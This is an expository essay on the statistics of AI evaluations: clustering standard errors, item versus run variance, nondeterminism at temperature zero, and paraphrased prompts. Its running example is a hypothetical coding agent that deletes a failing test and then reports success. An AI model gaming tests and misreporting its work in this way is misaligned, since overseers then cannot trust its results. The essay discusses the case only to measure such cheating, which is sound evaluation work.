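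Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the need to adjust standard errors depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned the treatment. Correlation between scores in the same group is not enough to justify a wider error bar. Suppose an economist estimates average income from a random sample of individuals. Incomes within a state are correlated, but the economist sampled people individually and so should not cluster by state. Clustering would make the interval too wide, possibly by a lot.

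In a 2017 draft, Abadie and colleagues base the decision to cluster standard errors on the study's design. Researchers should not cluster unless the population of interest contains clusters that are missing from the sample or they assigned the treatment to whole clusters. This holds even if clustering would change the standard error a great deal.

They illustrate this with an artificial population of 10 million people in 100 clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. The researcher samples 1% of individuals at random, and each person has an independent 50% chance of treatment. In one sample, the clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one 0.004. The ordinary one was appropriate because all 100 clusters appear in every sample and treatment is assigned independently to each person, so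 the clusters add no uncertainty. Over 10,000 repeated samples, confidence intervals based on the ordinary standard error contained the true effect about as often as they should, and those based on the clustered one were far too wide.

The same two questions apply to the coding agent. If the claim is about the 40 scenarios themselves, the sample includes every scenario of interest, so the laboratory should not cluster by scenario, however similar the 25 runs of each scenario are. If the claim is about scenarios like these, the sample leaves out nearly all the scenarios of interest, and the design effect applies in full. The intraclass correlation is the same in both cases. It shows how much clustering would change the error bar, but whether to cluster depends on the claim.

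What counts as a replicate also depends on how the treatment is assigned. When every farmer in a village receives the same treatment, Abadie and colleagues recommend clustering by village. In a comparison of training methods, each trained model corresponds to a village and its answers to the farmers, so following the same recommendation would mean clustering by model.

### Are the items a sample or the whole population?

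Most of the difference between the two error bars comes from treating the items as a sample. Miller does this by default. He assumes the questions are a random sample from an unseen, infinite "super-population," which lets an analyst use the score to study the underlying skill.

Some evaluators measure only how much the score changes when the same model repeats the same benchmark. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects that this leaves out what he calls data noise, the variation that comes from using one set of questions instead of another. In his example, model A always answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B always answers 52. If the test were repeated, B would lead by two questions every time. But with a different 100 questions, each model's count would typically shift by about five, so the lead is not reliable evidence that B is better.

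Whether B is better therefore depends on the claim. B is better by exactly two on those 100 questions, with no uncertainty to report, but we can't tell from this result whether it is better on other questions like them.

Wang accepts that sometimes only the specific questions matter. One of his examples is a driving theory test with public questions, where the candidate aims to learn those answers. Another is a set of important open problems, such as whether P equals NP. A model that settled that question would have done something valuable even if it couldn't settle similar ones. But he thinks most evaluations aim to measure an ability, so their analysis has to account for the sampling of questions.

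Miller and Wang agree on the usual case, but fixed sets may be more common in safety work than Wang's examples suggest. A laboratory might keep a list of 40 failures that users reported in an earlier version, and test whether the new version repeats them. That list is the whole population, so the only uncertainty comes from the runs. Reporting the result as the model's honesty score creates a problem, because readers will take it to cover situations that aren't on the list.

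*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is the full report behind NIST's distinction between these two targets. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the benchmark's own questions and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Neither is the correct target in general, so the evaluator should say which one the published figure estimates.

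NIST compared benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. As expected, the intervals were wider for generalized accuracy. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The results could then support a claim that one model beats another on the benchmark without showing that it is better at the subject the benchmark tests.

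A common formula divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST finds that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST also fits generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can treat the questions as a random factor. These models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions about the data.

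Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, another of the benchmarks, show that a single score can hide the distinction. The tested models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their performance was more consistent across repeated runs of a question but varied more between questions. With equal numbers of questions and many runs of each, the table score would therefore measure benchmark accuracy more precisely than the logic score, but generalized accuracy less precisely.

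### Nobody drew the items at random

All intervals for generalized accuracy face a serious objection. The formulas assume that scenarios are drawn at random from a population, but the hypothetical laboratory's staff wrote the 40 scenarios themselves, and no list of all possible scenarios exists to sample from.

Miller implies an answer by calling the population hypothetical. One can make this more concrete by defining the population as the scenarios that the same process might have produced instead, with the same staff, instructions and filters. The interval then estimates how much the score would change if the staff wrote another 40. That is useful, but most readers want to know more.

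The interval doesn't account for differences between scenarios from this process and the situations the agent will meet in use. If the staff tend to write scenarios in which cheating is unusually tempting, another 40 from them will share the bias, and 4,000 more would only estimate the wrong quantity very precisely. The mix of topics also affects what is being estimated. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the tested models, so a version with more chemistry would give lower scores.

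Evaluators could try to make up for the lack of random sampling by choosing items that cover the range of difficulty. This can work, and an interval that ignores this balancing may be too wide. But it requires knowing which items are difficult for models, and in the NIST analysis, question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models.

The objection is a good reason to describe the population modestly, but not to drop the between-item variance while still making the broad claim. Dropping it amounts to assuming that a new set of scenarios would produce exactly the same average. An evaluator who finds the hypothetical population too fanciful can restrict the claim to the 40 scenarios and publish the narrower interval.

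### Claims that need only one case

A claim that something happens in at least one case needs no replicates. Yarkoni says that, strictly, the verbal overshadowing study shows only that describing the face makes recognition harder for at least one video, with one face and one line-up. Psychologists would find that disappointing, but safety evaluators often want this kind of conclusion. If the agent deletes a failing test in one run of scenario 7 and then reports success, the laboratory knows that this model can cheat in this way. Another 999 runs could show how often it does so, but they could not change that conclusion.

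The single case has to be real. Suppose the agent is honest in all 1,000 runs and the grader wrongly marks 1% of honest runs as cheating. The laboratory will see about ten apparent cases of cheating, all of them false. Someone therefore has to read the record of the run and confirm that the agent deleted the test. Similarly, if the claim is that a model can solve a hard problem, someone has to check that the solution is correct and that the model did not find it in a file it should not have been able to open.

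The opposite claim, that a model cannot or will not do something, covers every case, so this exemption does not apply to it. If the agent cheats in none of the 1,000 runs, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that it cheats in fewer than about 0.3% of runs on these 40 scenarios. For a claim about similar scenarios, the number of independent replicates is 40. Even if the 40 were a random sample, up to 7% of similar scenarios could provoke cheating within 25 runs, and the laboratory could still have missed them all.

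The word "can" also causes confusion, because people use it for both reliable abilities and single successes. A company that says its agent can repair software usually means that the agent will succeed most of the time, which is a claim about a rate and needs replicates. The claim "Some language models cheat on coding tasks" is about language models at large, but one verified run of one model is enough to establish it. A claim that language models tend to cheat would need a sample of models.

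## Are repeated runs and reseeded samples replicates?

Researchers disagree about whether repeated answers from one language model are independent. Wang says that language models can give independent answers to the same question, which people can't do because they never completely forget their earlier thoughts. Milička (2024) says in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* that sending the same prompt again "does not yield independent trials", even at a high temperature, because every answer comes from the same distribution. Lin warns that treating one model's responses as independent observations increases the risk of false positives.

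Both sides are right, because they hold different things fixed. Suppose a tester knows that a coding agent behaves honestly in 70% of runs of scenario 7. The next run has a 70% chance of being honest whatever happened in the previous ones, so the runs are independent given the model and the prompt.

Now suppose the tester picks a scenario without knowing its rate, from a collection whose rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The chance that the next run is honest is 1/2 before any runs, 2/3 after one honest run, and 6/7 after five in a row. It rises because each run is evidence about the scenario's rate, and so about the next run, even though the model hasn't changed. For a claim that covers other scenarios or prompts, the runs are dependent.

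*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a later review by the same psychologist, makes this distinction. Separate answers to one prompt, each in a fresh context, "may be conditionally independent draws" from the model's output distribution. But a researcher who analyses 1,000 of them as 1,000 participants will get confidence intervals that are far too narrow. Milička's position is also closer to Wang's than it sounds. Milička accepts conclusions about the same model with the same settings and similarly chosen prompts, and points out that a tester can clear the context between trials so that one result doesn't influence the next.

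A reseeded sample is as independent as any other repeated run and has the same limits. If the system fully controls its randomness, repeating a run with the same seed reproduces the original result. This is useful for checking someone's work, but it adds no evidence about the model.

### Splitting the variance

Let x_i be the model's expected score on item i. The score on run j of that item is

s_ij = x_i + ε_ij

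where ε_ij is the luck of that run and averages zero. Two runs of one item share x_i but not ε, so across randomly chosen items their covariance is the variance of x, which is the between-item variance σ_b². Dividing by the total variance gives the intraclass correlation ρ. Once the item is fixed, x_i is a constant and the covariance is zero.

Averaging K runs of an item shrinks only the luck, which leads back to the earlier formula for the variance of an average, now with n items and K runs of each:

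Var(mean) = (σ_b² + σ_w²/K) / n

For scores of 0 or 1, the variance of item i's score across runs is x_i(1 − x_i), where x_i is the probability of scoring 1 on that item. The run-to-run variance σ_w² is the average of these variances over all items.

In Miller's case of evenly spread difficulty, the average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so σ_b² = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and σ_w² = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With 50 items, the standard error of the score falls as follows:

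| Runs per item | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error (percentage points) | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

A tester who pools the 1,000 answers from 20 runs per item and treats them as independent would report a standard error of 1.6 points. The true standard error would be at least 4.1 points however many runs were added, because that much would remain even if the tester knew the model's exact rate on all 50 items. Going from one run to four halves the variance, but going from 20 runs to infinitely many removes only 0.2 points from the standard error.

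If a multiple-choice question requires the model to answer in one token (a word or piece of a word), a tester can get the benefit of unlimited runs from a single run by using the probability the model gives to the correct choice as the score. Miller recommends this where possible. It doesn't work for agents or when the model reasons at length before answering.

To get a valid standard error for new items, the tester can average the runs of each item and treat the n averages as the data. Estimating the two variances separately takes at least two runs per item. The scatter within items gives σ_w². The variance of the item averages overestimates σ_b² because it also includes σ_w²/K, which the tester has to subtract. In Wang's comparison of two models on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, uncorrected estimates of between-item variance from five runs per problem had a typical error of 70%,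 even in simulations with 2,000 problems.

Some testers instead run the whole benchmark several times and report how much the overall score varies. This leaves out the between-item variance and is an inefficient way to estimate run-to-run variance. In Wang's example with 100 items and five runs, an estimate based on the five overall scores has about 500 times the variance of one based on the scatter within each item. The within-item estimate assumes that random variation is independent across items, which is true for sampling seeds but not for training seeds.

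### Two prompts, two scenarios

Hurlbert's beetle counts have a direct equivalent in AI testing. Suppose a laboratory compares two system prompts that have no effect on its agent's honesty, testing each prompt on a single, different scenario. The agent's true honesty rate is 50% in one scenario and 54% in the other, whichever prompt it receives. The laboratory then compares the two observed rates using a standard test with a 5% significance threshold.

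| Runs per prompt | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference (points) | 7.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| False positives | 9% | 43% | Nearly 100% |

As with the beetles, the test detects a real difference, but the difference is between the scenarios rather than the prompts. Running both prompts on the same scenario would keep the false positive rate at about 5% regardless of the number of runs, but the result would apply only to that scenario.

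Few laboratories would test each prompt on only one scenario, but giving each prompt its own set of scenarios has the same flaw. If the laboratory drew two sets of 20 scenarios from Miller's evenly spread difficulties, the gap between the sets' true averages would have a standard deviation of 9 points, more than twice the gap in the example.

Too few runs can also mislead. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises studies that treat one answer as representative of everything a model might produce from a prompt. If a researcher compares two prompts using one answer each, random variation between runs can look like an effect of the prompts. Repeated runs show how large that variation is, even when they can't support a claim about other items.

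### How much repetition has gained in practice

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances on a coding benchmark. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, with two prompts and five runs of each. The site's own judge tested all 15,840 programs. For each model they calculated

1 + σ_w²/σ_b²

which is the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of a score compared with a single run. It equals 1/ρ, the limit on how many independent answers one item can be worth. In Miller's evenly spread case it is 3, so unlimited runs would narrow a confidence interval by 42%.

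On the LeetCode problems, the median was only 1.34. Unlimited runs could therefore narrow the interval by 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the model that would gain most. The gains are limited because, on average, models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

Pooling the runs gave an interval about half the correct width for a claim about new problems and about twice the correct width for a claim about these 99. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the true average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

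These figures come from runs at a temperature of 0.3, lower than many evaluations use, on a benchmark with few problems of medium difficulty. Repeated runs would help more at higher temperatures or with more such problems. Zhou and colleagues still recommend two or three runs per item in a pilot, mainly because a tester can't estimate the two variances from one run per item.

In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 maths problems, in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. In 10 of 12 comparisons, which they call slices, the ranking from a single run ordered at least one pair of models differently from the ranking based on all three runs. The 12 slices are presumably the four combinations of language and prompt in each of the three runs.

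Yet the average standard error fell only about 5%, from 0.0288 with one run to 0.0273 with three. The paper says the standard error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of runs, which would have meant a 42% drop. The observed drop is much closer to what the variance formula predicts when differences between items dominate, which is about 11% at the paper's average ρ of 0.68.

The figure of 10 out of 12 needs some caution, because the three-run ranking used as the truth also contains luck and includes each single run. A slice counted as unstable if even one pair among the eight models swapped places, and none of the paper's verdicts on statistical significance changed between one run and three. Extra runs can make rankings more stable while barely changing the error bars because a ranking compares models on the same items.

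### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, a tester can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and analyse the differences. This is a paired comparison. With K runs per model on each of n items, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(x_A − x_B) + (σ_wA² + σ_wB²)/K] / n

where Var(x_A − x_B) = σ_bA² + σ_bB² − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B).

If both models find the same items hard, the covariance is positive and much of the between-item variance cancels. The run-to-run variances simply add, because one model's luck on an item says nothing about the other's. In another of Miller's examples, each model has a between-item variance of 1/12 and their expected scores have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is then 1/24, so pairing halves the between-item part from 1/6 to 1/12, at no extra cost. (Miller's paper prints 1/9, which doesn't follow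 from its own covariance.)

Wang measured run-to-run noise and item noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, run-to-run noise was usually larger, so averaging more runs could make the comparison much more precise. On MATH500, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from runs. It was about a sixth of the standard error from runs for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks.

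Wang also estimates the gain for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, an unpaired test with one run per problem needs a gap of 11 points for statistical significance. Either pairing or averaging many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' result, because the same variances can produce both. In their data, GPT-4.1 had a between-item variance of 0.188 and a run-to-run variance of 0.055, so items account for 78% of the variance in its score from a single run. Suppose a second model has the same two variances, and the two models' success rates across items have a correlation of 0.9. For the difference between the two models' scores, the between-item variance is 2 × 0.188 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.038 and the run-to-run variance is 2 × 0.055 = 0.11, so items account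 for only about a quarter of the total.

For any two models with equal variances, run-to-run noise accounts for most of the variance in a comparison with one run each whenever the correlation exceeds 1 − σ_w²/σ_b², which is 0.71 here. The correlation also explains the result from Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues. Their eight models were tested on the same problems, so much of the item noise that kept the error bars wide had little effect on the models' ranking.

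Wang's finding has exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, run-to-run noise was larger than item noise at a temperature of 0.8, but smaller at 0.2. All the benchmarks in the study measured correctness, so the pattern may not hold for tests of honesty or refusal. A statistically significant difference can also be tiny. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 61% chance, enough runs will always make the difference significant, but the tester still has to decide whether one percentage point matters.

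### Does temperature zero remove the problem?

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model choose its most probable next token every time. If this worked perfectly, every run of an item would be the same and σ_w² would be zero. Miller advises against removing noise this way unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

Suppose each item is a true-or-false question that the model answers in one token, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. At temperature zero, it correctly answers only the questions whose original chance was above one half. This removes the run-to-run variance but triples the between-item variance from 1/12 to 1/4. With 50 items, the standard error is 7.1 points, the same as for a single run at the original temperature, but more runs can no longer reduce it.

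Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. If the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1, its average score is 67% at the original temperature and 75% at temperature zero. If users will run the model at the original temperature, the 75% overstates the accuracy they will get.

In practice, temperature zero doesn't even guarantee identical answers. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition can affect the result. In an extreme example from msuiche's *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a difference in the last digit can change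 the model's choice when its two most probable tokens are nearly tied. Every later token may then differ.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* popularised this explanation. The AI company argues, as quoted by Willison (2025), that answers vary mainly because server load varies, which changes the batch size. According to msuiche, its researchers sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and received 80 different outputs, all of which matched for the first 102 tokens. The effect does not always appear. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on a smaller Qwen model, run alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight gave a different output, starting at token 58.

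Such small differences can noticeably affect a score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 9 points with numbers stored in a 16-bit format. With a more precise 32-bit format, the variation almost vanished.

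Small differences between runs have more chances to grow with agents, because each action affects what the agent sees next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each tested agent on SWE-bench Verified. At a temperature of 1, one agent solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the tasks, depending on the run. Lowering the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation for any agent, and for one agent the variation rose from 0.7% to 1.2%.

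The variation at temperature zero depends on the hardware and on other users' traffic, so it doesn't show how often the model would give each answer at the temperature people use. Testers who need exact reproducibility can get it if they accept slower runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program that runs language models. The mode is about 34% slower on average, and it accepts a seed for each request at temperatures above zero. A tester can then draw 20 different runs that someone else can reproduce exactly, but reproducing them doesn't increase the sample beyond 20.

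### When runs share more than the prompt

The calculations so far assume that runs are independent once the model and prompt are fixed. This assumption can fail, and it is more likely to fail with agents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that agents call tools, modify the state of their environment and adapt to intermediate results. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test in its first run, and the laboratory doesn't restore the files. The agent can't delete that test in the next 24 runs, so it may look honest in them because the test is already gone. Notes saved in a memory file can also carry over between runs. So can earlier answers in one long conversation, which is why Lin limits the claim of conditional independence to fresh contexts.

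A cache can make repeated runs more alike without changing the environment. If a provider stores the model's answer to a prompt and returns it each time the prompt is repeated, 25 requests produce one run and 24 copies. The run-to-run variance would be zero, which a tester could mistake for a sign that the model is very consistent.

Other faults affect every item at once. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared setups with different computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Scores differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and least resources. Thousands of runs on one setup would all share its advantage or disadvantage.

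Scores may also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score did not drift, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-run averages. Together, they spanned 14% of the scoring scale from peak to trough.

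The study covers one model and one problem, and the cause of the apparent cycles is unknown. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may use faster but less accurate methods when demand is high. If the cycles are real, a tester who does 1,000 runs in one afternoon could estimate the model's score for that afternoon precisely and still miss its long-run average by several points.

The variance formula can include such effects. Let σ_t² be the variance of whatever shifts all scores together within one session, meaning one period of testing on one setup. With T separate sessions, the variance of the mean becomes

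σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nK) + σ_t²/T

Adding items or runs does not reduce the last term. Suppose its standard deviation is 3 points and the tester does all 20 runs of Miller's 50 items in one session. For a claim about new items, the standard error rises from 4.3 to 5.2 points. For a claim about these 50 items alone, it rises from 1.3 to 3.3. The increase is larger for the narrower claim because its small standard error depends entirely on the runs being independent. Spreading the runs over ten independent sessions would reduce the narrower claim's standard error to 1.6 points.

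Existing data can reveal some of these problems. Zhou and colleagues checked whether pass rates differed between the five numbered runs of each problem, and whether runs with neighbouring numbers agreed unusually often. They found no sign of either. But they had sent the requests in large batch jobs and didn't know the order in which the providers processed them, so they couldn't have detected gradual drift. They also couldn't have detected a cached answer that came back every time. To test for independence, they recommend recording the time of each request or deliberately interleaving the runs of different items.

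## Are paraphrased prompts replicates?

A tester who has run scenario 7 of the coding evaluation 25 times could also reword it ten ways and run each version 25 times. "Make all the tests pass" might become "get the test suite passing", while the program, the failing test and the opportunity to cheat stay the same. The ten versions are a sample of ways to phrase scenario 7, so they support a claim about how honest the agent is in that scenario across phrasings, with a sample size of ten. For a claim about similar scenarios, the sample size is still one, even with 250 answers.

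Paraphrases add a level between items and runs. Let σ_v² be the variance in the model's expected score from one wording of an item to another. With n items, V wordings of each item and K runs of each wording, the variance of the average is

(σ_b² + σ_v²/V + σ_w²/(VK)) / n

More paraphrases shrink the second and third terms but not the between-item variance σ_b². When each item has only one wording, the data can't separate σ_v² from σ_b².

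If the tester can collect 25 answers per scenario, 25 wordings with one run each are at least as precise as one wording with 25 runs, because VK is 25 either way and V is larger with 25 wordings. But with one run per wording, the tester can't tell whether a different result came from the wording or from chance. Five wordings with five runs each would let the tester tell, and would leave fewer paraphrases to write and check.

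### Item wordings and shared templates

The formula assumes that each item has its own wordings, drawn separately from those of other items. Statisticians say that such wordings are nested in items. Many evaluations also put the same text around every item, such as a system prompt or an instruction to answer with one letter. This template is crossed with the items, because every item appears with it.

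A template can raise or lower the model's score on all items together, just as a testing session can. If σ_c² is the variance of that common shift from one template to another, V templates add σ_c²/V to the variance of the average, however many items there are. (A template may also suit some items better than others, but that part does average out over items.)

The table shows the 95% margin of error for a claim about similar scenarios. It is based on 25 runs per scenario, an average of 70%, an intraclass correlation of one third, and an assumed standard deviation of 4 percentage points for the effect of a wording.

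| Scenarios | Each scenario has its own wording | All scenarios share one template |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±8.6 points | ±11.6 points |
| 400 | ±2.7 points | ±8.3 points |
| 4,000 | ±0.9 points | ±7.9 points |

Separate wordings make the scenario averages more spread out, so a standard error based on those averages already includes their effect. A shared template moves all the averages together without changing their spread, so the standard error omits its effect. The tester would calculate almost the same small margin in both columns, but it would understate the error for the shared template.

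Testers can reduce the margin by using several templates. With ten templates and 400 scenarios, it falls from 8.3 to 3.7 points. Randomly assigning one of the ten templates to each scenario averages out most of the common shift without adding runs, so the tester doesn't have to run every template on every scenario.

### When a rewording changes the item

Rewordings are replicates only if they all measure the same thing. Messing requires prompt variants to share a task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method.

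A prompt that breaks the scoring can make models look extremely sensitive to phrasing. Messing tested five prompt variants on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Across four of them, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. The fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the answers ran on until they were cut off, so Messing excluded it. Including it and scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

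Rewording a prompt can also change how difficult the task is. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tests five kinds of rewording that it describes as semantically equivalent. But one deliberately adds ambiguity through conditional clauses and hedges such as "roughly", which arguably turns the prompt into a different task.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use a more precise criterion, which is that a change preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to find it is lost. A language model checked 100 examples of each type of change on each benchmark, and three experts checked smaller samples of the riskiest types. The crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

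This criterion allows typos and missing spaces, which can make a question harder to read without changing its answer. Whether such versions are replicates depends on the claim. They belong in the sample if the claim is about how a model handles messages from real users, who make typos. If the claim is about how much chemistry the model knows, they add a difficulty unrelated to chemistry.

Changing the answer format has larger effects. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the measured score by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and by 4.8 points on a test of social bias, but lowered it by 9.2 points on MMLU. It also changed which model ranked as least sycophantic. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the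 open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect both the question format and the scoring. Averaging the two formats as if they were paraphrases would hide these gaps.

The effect of raising a prompt's apparent stakes is harder to judge. An earlier study of "emotional prompting" reported that lines such as "This is very important to my career" greatly improve a model's answers. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested this on six models and 750 reasoning tasks, adding a randomly chosen line to each task. Accuracy rose by an insignificant 1%. The paper also found that the earlier study's claim of a 115% relative improvement relied on picking the best of 11 lines. Averaged over all 11, the earlier study's results showed an improvement of 4.42% on the same group of tasks.

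That result concerns correct answers to reasoning problems and may not carry over to tests of honesty. If a rewording of scenario 7 adds that a client will see the program in an hour, the agent has a new reason to delete the failing test. The tester should treat that version as a new scenario, or as a treatment to compare with the original.

Testers should read the variants and decide which are equivalent before seeing any scores. If they drop a paraphrase because it gave an unusual score, they remove variation that the paraphrases are meant to measure. Messing could cite the missing instruction to justify excluding the fifth prompt, whatever its score.

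### Paraphrases from one language model

Testers often use a language model to write the paraphrases. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all its rewrites, and Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o. A single model tends to repeat certain words and sentence patterns, so its paraphrases resemble each other. A hundred paraphrases from GPT-4o are a good sample of how GPT-4o would phrase a question, but they still represent only one source of phrasing.

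In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, paraphrases written by GPT-4o had little effect. For seven of eight models, even the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by no more than 1.2 points on average, while typos and other word-level changes lowered it by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Models may cope well with paraphrasing, but Romanou and colleagues suggest that rewriting by a language model may also make questions easier, either because it standardises the language or because models do better with text written by models.

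The eighth model, GPT-5, lost 5.7 points. It comes from the same developer as GPT-4o, so this result is some evidence against the idea that models find text from a closely related model especially easy, though one model isn't enough to settle the question. A better test would compare GPT-4o's paraphrases with paraphrases of the same questions by several people and by other models.

Some automated methods make the rewriting easier to check. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) requires the paraphrasing model to list every word it replaced and its substitute, so a reviewer can look for changes in meaning. This catches bad paraphrases but doesn't make the remaining ones more varied.

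### Why estimates of the effect differ so much

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the best-known figure, that formatting alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. It also cites a developer's report that one internal model gained 6 to 10 points on MMLU when the answer labels changed from "A" to "(A)". Later estimates of the share of variance due to prompt changes range from about half to almost none.

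| Source | What changed | Result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Formatting | Up to 76 points | Largest gap between formats |
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, padding, added text, paraphrases | About half for most open-weight models, over a quarter for commercial ones | Share of the variance of single answers |
| Messing, MMLU | Four equivalent prompts | 2.7% | Share of the variance of the average |
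| Messing, safety | Instructions to the graders | Under 0.5% | Share of the variance of the average |

These figures mostly don't contradict each other. The 76-point gap is an extreme case from 2023, and the gap between the best and worst formats tends to grow as researchers try more formats. The 76-point gap shows how badly a score can go wrong, but it is weak evidence of the typical difference between two reasonable prompts.

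Romanou and colleagues included many changes that make a prompt worse, whereas Messing compared prompts that a careful tester might choose. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so some of the variation they attribute to wording may come from differences between runs of the same prompt. They therefore describe their figure as an upper bound.

The last column of the table matters just as much. Suppose wording accounts for half the variance of single answers, and each change of wording affects different questions differently. With 200 questions and four wordings of each, the average contains 200 draws of question difficulty but 800 of wording, so wording accounts for only a fifth of its variance.

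The opposite can happen with a shared template. In the earlier example, a template effect with a standard deviation of 4 points makes up less than 1% of the variance of single answers. But with 400 scenarios and one template, it makes up 89% of the variance of the average, because the other effects have mostly averaged out. The figure from Romanou and colleagues combines both kinds of effect, so we can't tell from it how much of the wording error would remain in a larger benchmark.

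Messing's safety figure of 0.5% measures the effect of rewording the instructions to the language models that graded the answers, while the answers themselves stayed fixed. It therefore doesn't show that rewording a dangerous request has little effect on whether a model refuses it. Even for grading, the 0.5% covers only shifts common to all graders. Differences in how individual graders responded to the wording accounted for another 12.4%.

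A small average effect can still reorder models that have similar scores. Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

### Changing the whole method of questioning

Some evaluations measure the same thing in quite different formats. Researchers who study whether AI systems have interests of their own sometimes try to measure what a model prefers, and their published results disagree. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory and human oversight, using five methods and running each one five times. In one method the model chooses between two outcomes, and in another it predicts that choice. Two others find when a stated penalty makes the model stop collecting points, and in the last the model gives an exchange rate between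 outcomes.

Three models, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers to be included in the main analysis. For the other five, Hung separated the part of each model's preferences that stayed the same across instruments (variance 0.028) from the part that changed with the instrument (0.196, or 87.6% of the total). Some instability would appear by chance, so Hung also simulated data in which the instrument had no effect. In those simulations, the part that changed averaged 28% of the total, and it was below 37% in 95% of them.

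Hung summarises reliability with a generalisability coefficient, the share of the variance in a measured preference profile that a fresh set of instruments and runs would reproduce. With I instruments, R runs of each and a residual variance of 0.328, it is

G = 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196/I + 0.328/(IR))

For one run of one instrument, G is 0.05. Unlimited runs of that instrument would raise it only to about 0.12. With five instruments and five runs of each, G is 0.35. Doubling the runs raises it to 0.38, while doubling the instruments instead raises it to 0.52. To reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, a study would need about 38 instruments.

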